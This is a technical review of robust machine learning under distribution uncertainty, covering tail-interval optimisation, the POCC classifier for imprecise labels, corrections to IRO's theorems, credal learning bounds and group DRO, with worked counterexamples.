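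### Training on the two ends of the range

Instead of searching over the continuum, one can keep only its ends. Earlier, the extreme points of a credal set were enough to decide whether one model dominates another, but the lowest and highest risks contain much less information. With three domains, the risk profiles (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) both range from 0.1 to 0.9, although the first dominates the second. The profile (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) also has this range, with the first profile's risks in reverse order.

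*Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente, 2026) applies this idea to the losses on individual training examples. Singh and colleagues had suggested a similar extension of IRO for data from a single source, treating each example as its own domain. Set-valued optimisation assigns each model a set of values instead of a single number. Here the set is an interval, and one interval is at least as good as another if neither its lower end nor its upper end is higher. MGDA therefore has two objectives to minimise, the lower end and the upper end.

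The learner could use the smallest and largest losses as the ends, but these depend on single examples. Giovannelli and colleagues use averages over the tails. If $z(t)$ is the loss that a share $t$ of the examples does not exceed, the lower-tail and upper-tail averages are

$$L_p=\frac1p\int_0^p z(t)\,dt,\qquad U_p=\frac1{1-p}\int_p^1 z(t)\,dt.$$

$U_p$ is CVaR, applied to examples. They also prove a formula for $L_p$ that matches the one for CVaR:

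$$L_p=\max_v\Bigl\{v-\frac1p\,\mathbb E[\max(v-Z,0)]\Bigr\},$$

where $Z$ is the loss on a random example. The two objectives are not equally easy to minimise. $L_p$ is the lowest average over reweightings of the examples, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex, so even logistic regression becomes a non-convex problem.

When the two tails are equally long, the interval is the range of risk over a credal set. For example, $L_{0.1}$ and $U_{0.9}$ are the lowest and highest risks over all reweightings in which no example has more than ten times its equal share of the weight. The two objectives leave out the 80% of losses between these tails. Suppose two models are each tested on ten examples. Both have a loss of 0 on two examples and 1 on another two, but on the remaining six, one model has a loss of 0.1 and the other has 0.9. With tails of 20%, both models have the interval $[0,1]$,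 although their average losses are 0.26 and 0.74.

If both objectives use the same $p$, nothing is left out, because

$$p\,L_p+(1-p)\,U_p=\mathbb E[Z].$$

The ERM model minimises this weighted sum, so it is Pareto optimal for the two tails. In this case the method differs from ERM only in which Pareto optimal model it picks. Some other Pareto optimal models do better than ERM on easy examples and worse on hard ones. Singh and colleagues wanted to exclude something close to this when they objected to operators that favour easy domains.

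Giovannelli and colleagues choose a model by first approximating the whole set of trade-offs. They keep a list of candidate models, perturb each one, run several short stretches of stochastic MGDA from every candidate, discard the dominated results and repeat. They then pick a knee point, where improving one objective a little would make the other much worse. To find it, they join neighbouring points on the trade-off curve with straight lines and take the point with the sharpest angle. A small error in one of several closely spaced points can create a sharp angle, so the choice depends partly on which candidates the search finds.

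Giovannelli and colleagues compared the knee model with ERM using logistic regression on the Adult income data and the German credit-risk data. Both methods ran for 1,500 iterations with an initial step size of 1.3. They then changed the share of positive cases in the test data by removing examples of one class, drew 30 test sets and measured the variance of the loss across them. The knee model had lower variance than ERM at every share tested on the income data, and also had lower variance on the credit data.

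The comparison does not show that the knee model is more robust, because it uses the variance of the average loss for ERM but the variance of a weighted sum of the two tail averages for the knee model. If that sum were always half the average loss, its variance would be a quarter of ERM's even for the same model. An inaccurate model can also have low variance. A model that gives every person a 50% chance of a high income has a log loss of 0.69 on every test set, so its variance is zero.

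A second experiment on the income data uses the same measure for every method. It adds a fairness loss, the squared covariance between gender and the model's score, and trains on the lower and upper tails of both losses, which gives four objectives. Giovannelli and colleagues find one knee for accuracy and one for fairness, then combine the two solutions in a weighted sum, which need not be Pareto optimal. They score each model by the variance of its fairness loss divided by its average accuracy, where lower is better. The combined model had the lowest score at every class share, ahead of a knee model trained on accuracy and fairness without the tails, and ERM came last. This is better evidence that training on the tails helps. But halving the variance would improve the score even if accuracy fell by 40%, so the score is a poor measure of accuracy.

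### Sets of possible labels

The lowest and highest risks are easier to compute when only the labels are uncertain. Suppose ten pathologists classify a slide, and seven call it benign, two borderline and one malignant. A soft label turns these votes into the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, keep only the share of the most popular class, $\alpha=0.7$, as a lower bound on its probability. The set of possible labels then contains every distribution that gives benign a probability of at least 0.7.

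A model's risk depends on which distribution is chosen from each image's set. Wang and Chau note that training a predictor for every combination of choices would be an infinite-task problem, like those that Brault and colleagues and IRO address, and that sampling the tasks could take a lot of computation. Their method, the pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier (POCC), instead trains two predictors that share every layer except the last. One minimises the highest risk that the label sets allow, and the other minimises the lowest.

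Under the log loss, finding the worst and best labels takes one pass over the classes. The fixed share $\alpha$ stays on the most popular class. The pessimistic predictor's target puts the remaining $1-\alpha$ on the class to which that predictor gives the lowest probability, and the optimistic predictor's target puts it on the class to which that predictor gives the highest. If both predictors output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the slide, the pessimistic target is (0.7, 0, 0.3), with a loss of 1.05, and the optimistic target is (1, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.51. The soft label would give a loss of 0.83. Most of the extra computation comes from the second output layer.

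If the two predictors could fit this slide perfectly, the pessimistic one would predict (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the least predictable distribution in the set, and the optimistic one would predict (1, 0, 0). POCC returns all mixtures of the two predictions and uses their midpoint, here (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), when it needs a single answer. Every mixture gives borderline and malignant equal probability, so the pathologists' distribution, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), is not among them. The difference between a slide that may be borderline and one that may be malignant could matter a great deal to a doctor.

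The distance between the two predictions measures uncertainty. Here it is 0.3, the share of pathologists who did not choose the most popular class. Unlike IRO's models, which are trained for each $\lambda$, the intermediate mixtures are not trained for intermediate levels of caution. Training can also reinforce the optimistic predictor's mistake when no class has a majority. If the most popular class has 40% support and the predictor gives another class a higher probability, its target assigns that other class 60%, and training can converge to that target.

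Wang and Chau prove a bound on the risk of the midpoint prediction. Compared with the best model that makes both predictions the same, its excess log loss is at most a sum of terms for limited data, model complexity and imperfect training, plus a penalty for imprecise labels. If the network's raw class scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, this penalty is

$$2A\,\mathbb E[1-\alpha(X)].$$

Adding more images does not reduce it. With $A=5$ and an average $\alpha$ of 0.9, it is 1.0, which is large compared with the log loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

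The bound also requires each set to contain the true label distribution, so the true probability of the most popular class must be at least $\alpha$. Votes from a few people often violate this condition. If 60% of all pathologists would call a slide benign, a panel of ten has a 38% chance of producing seven or more votes for benign, and the resulting set would exclude the true distribution. Wang and Chau acknowledge that the condition may fail when labels come from a limited number of annotators or an imperfect model. Lowering $\alpha$ makes such failures less likely but increases the penalty.

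They tested POCC on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100). One set of CIFAR-10 labels came from about 50 people per image. Other labels came from a trained network's predictions or from label smoothing, which moves a small fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes. The table shows averages over ten runs for POCC and for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the model rejects more and more of the uncertain ones.

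| Images and source of labels | Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Selective accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, people | POCC | 87.0 | 2.9 | 97.1 |
| | Ensemble | 87.0 | 4.3 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained network | POCC | 95.5 | 3.0 | 99.5 |
| | Ensemble | 94.2 | 9.5 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-100, trained network | POCC | 77.2 | 10.6 | 90.6 |
| | Ensemble | 72.7 | 29.9 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% smoothing | POCC | 79.3 | 2.7 | 93.4 |
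| | Ensemble | 80.3 | 9.1 | 93.8 |

POCC does about as well as the ensemble with far less computation, and much better when the labels come from a trained network. It may do better on those labels partly because Wang and Chau flattened the network's predictions for these tests, a common practice when one network learns from another. The ensemble learned to match the flattened probabilities, which probably made it underconfident. POCC's midpoint moves probability back to the most popular class, as it did from 0.7 to 0.85 for the slide. Training on soft labels sharpened by the same amount would test whether the two predictors are needed.

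On the labels from people, Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several runs of one network with random units switched off, had a lower calibration error than POCC, at 0.9%, but its accuracy was only 85.6%. None of the six methods that Wang and Chau compared with POCC trains on a sample of the distributions inside the label sets, so the experiments do not measure how much accuracy or calibration POCC loses by using only the two ends.

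## Conditions under which training gives risk-optimal models

Singh and colleagues support IRO with four results. Theorem 4.1 covers a single training step, Propositions 3.6 and 3.7 identify the optimal augmented models, and Proposition 4.2 covers training on finite data. Proposition 3.6 holds as published, but the other three results need further assumptions.

Let $f_\lambda(\xi)$ be the CVaR at level $\lambda$ of an augmented model with parameters $\xi$, and let $v_\lambda$ be its gradient. The model is optimal at level $\lambda$ if no model in the class $H$ has a lower CVaR at that level.

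### When one step lowers every objective

IRO steps in the direction $-v$, where $v$ is the average gradient under $Q^*$, the distribution that makes this average shortest. According to Theorem 4.1, a suitable step size always gives a model that dominates the previous one. The theorem assumes only that each $f_\lambda$ is continuously differentiable in $\xi$, which is enough for finitely many objectives but not for a continuum of them.

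The shortest average gradient may not exist, because Singh and colleagues define $Q$ as a probability density. If the model has one parameter and $v_\lambda=1+\lambda$, the average gradient under any density is above 1, and only a point mass at $\lambda=0$ brings it down to 1. The proof also needs point masses, because it compares $Q^*$ with a distribution concentrated on a single level. Allowing every probability distribution on $[0,1]$ and requiring $v_\lambda$ to be continuous in $\lambda$ fixes both problems. The gradients then form a closed and bounded curve, so their weighted averages form a closed and bounded set, which must contain a shortest vector. The range of $\lambda$ must be compact (closed and bounded), because the example would again have no minimum if the range left out $\lambda=0$.

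Even when $Q^*$ exists, there may be no step size that works for every level. Take

$$f_\lambda(\xi)=1+\xi+\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda}\quad(\lambda>0),\qquad f_0(\xi)=1+\xi,$$

for $\xi$ between $-1$ and 1. At $\xi=0$ every gradient is 1, so $v=1$. A step of size $\eta$ changes $f_\lambda$ by $-\eta+\eta^2/\lambda$, which is negative only if $\eta<\lambda$. However short the step, it raises the objective at the positive levels below $\eta$.

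This cannot happen if the gradient is continuous in $\lambda$ and $\xi$ together. On a compact range of levels, there is then a distance $r>0$ such that moving the parameters by at most $r$ changes every $v_\lambda$ by at most $|v|/2$. Since $v\cdot v_\lambda\ge|v|^2$ at the starting point, the product of $v$ with each gradient stays at or above $|v|^2/2$ along the whole step. By the mean value theorem,

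$$f_\lambda(\xi-\eta v)\le f_\lambda(\xi)-\frac{\eta}{2}|v|^2\quad\text{for every }\lambda,\text{ if }\eta\le r/|v|.$$

The theorem also has to exclude $v=0$, where the step leaves the model unchanged.

CVaR does not meet the smoothness condition everywhere, because it has a kink where two domains have the same risk but their ranks carry different weights. In the two-risk example, both risks are 2.25 at $\theta=1.5$, with derivatives of 3 and $-4$, so the higher risk rises on both sides of that point. The optimum for every level from 1/8 upwards is at this kink, so the condition fails at the optimum for all these levels. If a program took the derivative of the highest risk to be 3, a step of size 0.1 would lead to $\theta=1.2$ and raise the highest risk from 2.25 to 3.81, and a shorter step would also raise it.

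Ties are hard to avoid in augmented models. If one hospital has the highest risk at $\lambda=0$ and another at $\lambda=1$, and the risks change continuously with $\lambda$, two hospitals must tie for the highest risk at some $\lambda$ in between.

Optimisation theory can handle objectives with kinks. *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020) defines a point as stationary if, in every direction, at least one objective has a directional derivative (its rate of change in that direction) of zero or more. *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) extends steepest descent to several convex objectives with kinks. For CVaR, the learner can look for the shortest weighted average of the gradients for every ordering of the tied risks. At $\theta=1.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the derivatives 3 and $-4$ then have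 a weighted average of zero, and training correctly stops there. The published version of IRO uses only one gradient per level.

### What it means when training stops

IRO stops when the gradient averaged over some distribution of levels is zero. Singh and colleagues call such a point C-Pareto stationary and introduce stationarity as a check for C-Pareto optimality. The check can rule out a model but generally cannot confirm that it is optimal.

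For finitely many smooth objectives, even weakly Pareto optimal points must be stationary. A point is weakly Pareto optimal if no other point is better on every objective, and stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves this with Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, which guarantees such an average because no direction lowers all the objectives at a weakly optimal point. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives the same conclusion for points that are weakly optimal only among their neighbours.

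With a continuum of levels, the definition of C-Pareto stationarity again has to allow point masses. If the model in the two-risk example ignores $\lambda$, then $\theta=1.6$ is the only minimiser of the average risk, so no other value dominates it. The gradient at $\theta=1.6$ is zero at $\lambda=0$ and positive at every other level, so its average over levels is positive under any density. The model is therefore C-Pareto optimal but not C-Pareto stationary under the published definition. It becomes stationary if the definition allows a point mass at $\lambda=0$.

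Without convexity, a stationary point need not be risk-optimal. If every objective is $(\theta^2-1)^2$, the gradient at $\theta=0$ is zero, but the objective is 1 there and 0 at $\theta=1$. Training that starts at $\theta=0$ stays there, even though it is a local maximum of every objective.

If every $f_\lambda$ is convex and the average gradient under $Q$ is zero at $\xi$, then $\xi$ minimises the average objective $J_Q$. No model can then be better than $\xi$ at every level, because it would have a lower $J_Q$, so $\xi$ is weakly C-Pareto optimal.

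A weakly Pareto optimal model can sometimes be improved on one distribution without doing worse on any other. Suppose two hospitals have risks $\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_2^2$, and training stops at $(0,5)$. The first risk is already at its minimum, so no model has lower risk at both hospitals. But $(0,0)$ has the same risk at the first hospital and lowers the second hospital's risk from 25 to 0. Hu and colleagues note that, for a finite list of objectives, strict convexity rules this out because every stationary point is then fully Pareto optimal.

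Augmented models generally lack this protection, even when the original risks are strictly convex. With $\theta(\lambda)=a+b\lambda$, a change in $a$ can cancel a change in $b$ at any one level, leaving $\theta(\lambda)$ unchanged, so $f_\lambda$ is flat in that direction. IRO could therefore stop at $a=1.6$ and $b=0$ in the earlier example, even though that model is only weakly C-Pareto optimal and $1.6-0.1\lambda$ dominates it. If the distribution that cancels the gradients puts weight on two different levels, $J_Q$ is strictly convex in $a$ and $b$, so its minimiser is unique and no other model dominates it. If IRO stops with all its weight on one level, the model may still be dominated.

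The appendix to the IRO paper contains a step that also needs convexity. Singh and colleagues argue that if a better model exists anywhere, some direction must improve the current one locally. They take the displacement $w$ that leads to the better model and then let its length shrink to zero. A distant model can be better even when all short moves towards it make things worse. For convex objectives, however, each $f_\lambda$ lies above its tangent, so

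$$w\cdot v_\lambda\ge f_\lambda(\xi)-f_\lambda(\xi-w)\ge0,$$

with a strict inequality wherever the better model has lower risk. Theorem 4.1 survives without this step, because its conclusion follows from $v\cdot v_\lambda\ge|v|^2$ and a common step size. But the risks of a neural network are not convex in its weights, so IRO can stop at a model that is far from optimal.

### Models that are optimal at every level

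Propositions 3.6 and 3.7 describe which models are best but not how to find them. The propositions hold without smoothness or convexity, provided that the augmented class has enough capacity to contain a model $h^*$ that is optimal at every level.

By Proposition 3.6, if $h^*$ exists, the C-Pareto optimal augmented models are exactly those that are optimal at every level. If $g$ is optimal at every level, no model is better at any level, so none dominates it. If $g$ is not optimal at some level, $h^*$ is better there and at least as good at every other level, so $h^*$ dominates $g$. An augmented model can give a different answer at each level, so improving it at one level doesn't require making it worse at another. There are still trade-offs between hospitals, because each level combines their risks into one number.

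The capacity condition fails for small models. In the two-risk example, the best $\theta$ falls along a curve until $\lambda=1/8$ and then stays at 1.5, so no straight line $a+b\lambda$ can match it. The condition can also fail for a large network if the best model jumps at some $\lambda$, because a network whose predictions vary continuously with $\lambda$ can approximate the jump but not reproduce it.

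Proposition 3.7 concerns training with a fixed distribution $Q$. It states that any model $g$ that minimises $J_Q$ is optimal at every level where $Q$ has positive density. The statement does not mention $h^*$, but the proof relies on it. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the CVaR of $g$ at level $\lambda$ minus that of $h^*$. It is never negative, because $h^*$ is optimal. Since $g$ minimises the average,

$$\mathbb E_{\lambda\sim Q}[D(\lambda)]=J_Q(g)-J_Q(h^*)\le0.$$

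A nonnegative quantity can have an average of zero only if it is zero with probability one. So $g$ is optimal at almost every level under $Q$, which is slightly weaker than the published claim. A model could make absurd predictions at exactly $\lambda=0.3$ without changing $J_Q$. Continuity rules this out, because if $D$ were positive at 0.3, it would be positive on an interval around 0.3, and its average would be positive. Networks with FiLM layers or hypernetworks normally have risks that change continuously with $\lambda$. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved a similar result in 2020, assuming continuity and unlimited capacity.

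With enough capacity, every $Q$ that covers all the levels leads to the same risks, so choosing $Q$ again at each step does not improve the final result. Any advantage of IRO over a uniform prior must come from limited capacity, from stopping training before it reaches the minimum, or from differences in how the two methods overfit.

A model that ignores $\lambda$ is the extreme case of limited capacity. In the two-risk example, a uniform prior leads to $\theta=1.5$. A Beta(1, 20) prior, which also covers every level but puts most of its weight near zero, leads to about 1.57. IRO with small steps reaches 1.6 if training starts at 2, and 1.5 if it starts at 1 and handles the tie correctly. All four runs end at C-Pareto optimal models, so C-Pareto optimality can't be used to choose between them. Which model training reaches depends on the weights for a fixed prior and on the starting point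 for IRO.

Fixed priors also have a guarantee for small models that IRO lacks. If $Q$ covers every level and the objectives are continuous in $\lambda$, any global minimiser of $J_Q$ is C-Pareto optimal, whatever the model's capacity. A dominating model would be better on some interval of levels and no worse elsewhere, so its average objective would be lower. IRO can stop at a dominated model, as it did at $a=1.6$ and $b=0$. The fixed-prior guarantee applies only to global minimisers, however, and training a neural network rarely comes with proof that it has found one.

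### Learning from finite data

Proposition 4.2 covers training on $n$ examples from each domain and $m$ levels drawn from a fixed $Q$. The learner picks the augmented model $\hat g$ with the lowest average empirical objective over those levels. The operator then uses a level $\lambda_{\text{op}}$ that the learner did not know. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, the proposition states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk at $\lambda_{\text{op}}$ is at most

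$$M\sqrt{2A}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,(1-q)(1-q^m)}}\right),\qquad A=\log\frac{6\,(1-q^m)}{\delta-q^m}.$$

The number $q$ is between 0 and 1, and is small when $Q$ has high density near $\lambda_{\text{op}}$. The bound requires $\delta$ to exceed $q^m$, and it falls as $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$. With $M=1$, 10,000 examples per domain, 1,000 levels, $q=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.34, of which 0.31 is due to the limited number of levels.

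The proof uses an imaginary filter that rejects a fraction $q$ of the drawn levels, chosen so that the average objective over the remaining levels matches the objective at $\lambda_{\text{op}}$. It then applies McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent terms is likely to differ from its expected value.

One weak point is the assumption that the aggregator is linear, meaning it combines the domain risks with fixed weights. CVaR does this only at $\lambda=0$. At other levels, its weights depend on which risks are highest, so estimation errors don't average out. Suppose two hospitals each have a true risk of 0.3, and each estimate is independently 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. Each estimate averages 0.3, but the higher of the two averages 0.35.

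This gap is easy to repair. CVaR is a maximum over weighted averages of the risks, so

$$|\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(\hat R)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(R)|\le\max_i|\hat R_i-R_i|.$$

If every domain's risk is well estimated, so is CVaR at every level. Controlling the errors on all $d$ domains at once adds only a $\log d$ term under the square root in the error bound.

A more serious problem is that the proof applies McDiarmid's inequality as if the model were fixed before anyone saw the data, although training chooses the model to fit those data. Suppose every slide in every hospital is benign, no slide appears twice, and the class contains every possible classification rule. One rule calls the training slides benign and all other slides malignant. Its empirical risk is 0, so it qualifies as $\hat g$, but its true risk is 1. The rule that calls every slide benign has a true risk of 0. For any fixed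 $q$, the published bound on the difference between these true risks shrinks to zero as $n$ and $m$ grow, so the proposition is false unless the size of the class is limited. The ERM guarantee at the start of the report avoided this problem with a term in $\log|H|$.

The drawn levels raise the same problem, because an augmented model can be optimal at all $m$ of them and useless at every other level, and $\lambda_{\text{op}}$ will almost never be one of the $m$. The filter argument also assumes that the risks of $\hat g$ and of the best empirical model have a joint density in the plane. As $\lambda$ varies, this pair of risks normally traces a curve, which has zero area, so the pair has no joint density.

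A corrected result needs smoothness in $\lambda$. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest gap between empirical and true risk over all models in $H$ and all domains. Let $\hat g$ be optimal on the training data at each drawn level, and suppose that its excess empirical risk changes by at most $K$ times any change in $\lambda$. If $Q$ has a density of at least $c$ around $\lambda_{\text{op}}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some drawn level lies within $\log(1/\delta)/(2cm)$ of it, provided that this distance does not reach past 0 or 1. The excess risk at $\lambda_{\text{op}}$ is then at most

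$$2\Delta_n+\frac{K\log(1/\delta)}{2cm}.$$

For classes of limited complexity, $\Delta_n$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$. The term for the levels falls as $1/m$, faster than in the published bound, because one nearby level is enough. Both this result and the original proposition apply to a global minimiser under a fixed $Q$. IRO changes $Q$ at every step, so neither result directly covers the model IRO produces.

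### Bounds for ordinary training under a credal set

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) studies a different problem, in which all $n$ training examples come from one unknown member $P$ of a credal set and the learner uses ordinary ERM with the 0–1 loss. Knowledge of the set tightens the guarantee but does not change the training.

In the simplest case, the class is finite and contains a model with zero risk under $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model's risk is then at most

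$$\varepsilon=\frac{\log|B|+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $B$ contains the models whose risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ under at least one extreme point of the credal set. The classical bound has $|H|$ in place of $|B|$. With a million models, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the classical bound is 0.017. If only a thousand models were bad anywhere in the set, the new bound would be 0.010. Caprio and colleagues describe this as a faster rate, but for a fixed class both bounds fall as $1/n$ and only the constant differs. The gain also shrinks as the credal set grows, because more models are then bad somewhere in it.

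When no model has zero risk, Caprio and colleagues bound the excess risk by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log|B'|+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $B'$ contains the models whose average loss on the sample is far from their risk under some extreme point. This set depends on the sample, so its size is random. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of the models in $B'$ as though the set were fixed in advance, which is invalid. The classical version, with $|H|$ in place of $|B'|$, still holds. For the same million models and 1,000 examples, it gives 0.19.

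For infinite classes, they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of a model in the class can match random signs attached to the examples. They take the largest complexity over the extreme points of the credal set, claiming that this equals the largest over the whole set. The equality can fail because complexity, unlike risk, is not linear in $P$. It depends on $n$ draws together, and a mixture can produce far more varied samples than any of its components.

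The difference can be large enough to make the theorem false. Suppose there are a million slides, and each extreme point always produces one particular slide with its correct label. Let $P$ be the equal mixture of the extreme points, and let the class contain every way of labelling the slides. Under an extreme point, the sample is one slide repeated $n$ times, so the class can fit little noise and its complexity is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the published bound on excess risk is at most 0.15. But a sample of 1,000 from $P$ contains at most 1,000 of the million slides, and ERM may mislabel all the others, giving an error rate of at least 99.9%. Using the largest complexity over the whole credal set makes the theorem correct, but that complexity is harder to calculate.

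These bounds apply when the model is used on data from $P$ itself. For data from another member of the set, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter, the term that made the bound useless for the X-rays. This term is small for some narrower sets. If every member puts weight 0.95 on one common distribution and 0.05 on an arbitrary one, the diameter is at most 0.05, so moving to another member adds at most five percentage points to the error rate. All of this assumes that the credal set contains $P$, and Caprio and colleagues leave guaranteeing that to future work.

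### Learning from imprecise labels

Campagner (2023), in *Credal Learning*, analyses the case where each image comes with a credal set of label distributions, as in the work of Wang and Chau. Optimistic training minimises the lowest loss that each set allows, and pessimistic training minimises the highest. Two numbers describe the annotators. The ambiguity $\alpha$ is the average diameter of their sets, and the error $\eta$ is the average distance from the true label distribution to the nearest member of the set. The expected gap between a model's true risk and its loss on the imprecise training labels is then at most

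$$2\mathcal R_n+L(\eta+\alpha),$$

where $\mathcal R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity for $n$ examples and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the label distribution. More images reduce only the first term.

Unlike the bound of Wang and Chau, this one allows sets that miss the true distribution, because $\eta$ accounts for the error. Ambiguity loosens both bounds similarly. Campagner shows that the KL divergence, with all probabilities kept above 0.01, has $L=\log100\approx4.6$ when distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Sets with an average diameter of 0.2 then add 0.92 to the bound, even if every set contains the true distribution. Both results are upper bounds, so neither shows that training on imprecise labels must do this badly.

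To turn the range of losses into one number for training, Campagner recommends the midpoint between the optimistic and pessimistic losses. The midpoint minimises the largest possible distance to the loss under any distribution in the set. If the losses for a slide range from 0.5 to 1.1, the midpoint is 0.8 and the true loss is at most 0.3 away, provided the set contains the true distribution.

The further claim that the midpoint gives the lowest upper bound on the true risk does not follow. The bound adds the largest possible distance to the training loss, which gives $0.8+0.3=1.1$ for the midpoint and $0.5+0.6=1.1$ for optimistic training. Campagner's theorem puts the midpoint sum at 0.8, which contradicts the formula for the distance in the same paper. Both sums equal the pessimistic loss, which is already an upper bound. A learner who wants the lowest guaranteed risk should therefore minimise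 the pessimistic loss directly. Campagner shows that this is NP-hard for arbitrary credal sets, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, but it is manageable when the extreme points are few and easy to list.

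## Training for the worst case in the set

A learner who wants the lowest guaranteed risk can minimise the highest risk in the set directly. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). For a credal set with extreme points $P_1,\dots,P_d$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^d q_iR_i(\theta),\qquad q_i\ge0,\quad \sum_iq_i=1.$$

For a fixed model, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest risk. Training on that domain alone makes the weight jump whenever a different domain comes to have the highest risk, so practical methods change the weights gradually.

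### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the standard algorithm for data that come in known groups, such as hospitals. Each step draws a group at random, then an example from that group, and computes the loss. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight. With exact risks in place of single losses, one step is

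$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta R_i(\theta)}}{\sum_jq_j\,e^{\eta R_j(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\sum_iq_i\,g_i.$$

A group's weight therefore depends on the sum of its past losses, and stays high for a while after the group has stopped being the worst. The sampled version needs only one gradient per step, while MGDA needs one for every domain. Sagawa and colleagues found that the sampled version took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

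For the earlier risks $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(\theta-2)^2+1.25$, training starts at $\theta=2$ with equal weights and both step sizes at 0.1. The risks are 4 and 1.25, so the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. The weighted gradient is 2.27, and the step leads to $\theta=1.77$, where the first risk falls to 3.14 and the second rises to 1.46. Further steps converge to the worst-case solution found earlier, $\theta=1.5$, with weights of 4/7 and 3/7.

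### When training reaches a saddle point

The problem can be read as a game in which the learner picks $\theta$ and an adversary picks the weights $q$. At a saddle point $(\theta^*,q^*)$, no other $\theta$ has a lower weighted risk under $q^*$, and no other $q$ gives $\theta^*$ a higher one. A saddle point exists if the risks are continuous and convex in $\theta$, and $\theta$ ranges over a compact convex set. It follows, as Sagawa and colleagues state, that any minimax model also minimises the ordinary risk under some distribution in the set.

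Knowing the saddle-point mixture of the distributions may not be enough to find the minimax model. Suppose two distributions have risks $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. The minimax solution is $\theta=0$, and the saddle-point weights are equal. But every $\theta$ has the same risk under equal weights, so ordinary training on the equal mixture could return $\theta=1$, which has a worst risk of 2, compared with 1 at $\theta=0$.

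The same example shows why the convergence guarantee covers an average. When $\theta$ is positive, the first risk is higher and its weight grows, which pushes $\theta$ down. By the time $\theta$ reaches zero the first weight is too large, so $\theta$ overshoots, and the pair keeps circling the saddle point. The average of the parameters over the run does approach it. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound the expected gap between the average model's highest risk and the lowest possible one by

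$$2d\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log d)}{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the constants bound the parameters, the gradients and the losses. With five domains and all three constants equal to 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 261,000 steps. Curvature damps the circling, which is why the example with $\theta=1.5$ converged without averaging.

Without convexity there may be no saddle point. One example is $R_1=1-(1-\theta)^2$ and $R_2=1-\theta^2$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The minimax solution is $\theta=\frac12$, where both risks are 0.75. Only equal weights cancel the two gradients there, but under equal weights $\theta=\frac12$ has the highest weighted risk of any model, and $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ have the lowest, 0.5. Group DRO moves away from the solution even if it starts close by. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example in which the minimax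 model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst loss of 1. For neural networks, there is no proof that saddle-point weights exist or that the loop converges, so the case for group DRO rests on experiments.

### Balls around the data

When the set is a ball around the training data, the adversary puts weights on examples instead of domains. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study CVaR over examples and balls in the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared difference between each example's relative weight $nq_i$ and 1. In both cases the learner finds the worst weights $q^*$ for the current losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and then steps against

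$$\sum_{i=1}^nq_i^*\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

The worst weights have simple forms. CVaR gives equal weight to the worst share of the examples and none to the rest. For the other two sets it is easiest to replace the fixed radius by a penalty of $c$ times the divergence. Setting derivatives to zero then gives

$$q_i^*=\frac1n\max\Bigl(0,\,1+\frac{\ell_i-v}{c}\Bigr)\ \text{for chi-square},\qquad q_i^*\propto e^{\ell_i/c}\ \text{for KL},$$

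where $v$ makes the weights add up to one. The table applies each rule to four examples, with $c=1$ and CVaR at level 0.5.

| Set | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 1.3 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Chi-square | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| KL | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

If no weight reaches zero, the penalised chi-square objective equals the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by $2c$, so it penalises uneven losses. With a Wasserstein ball, the learner has to search for a nearby, harder version of each image and compute the gradient there, because reweighting is not enough.

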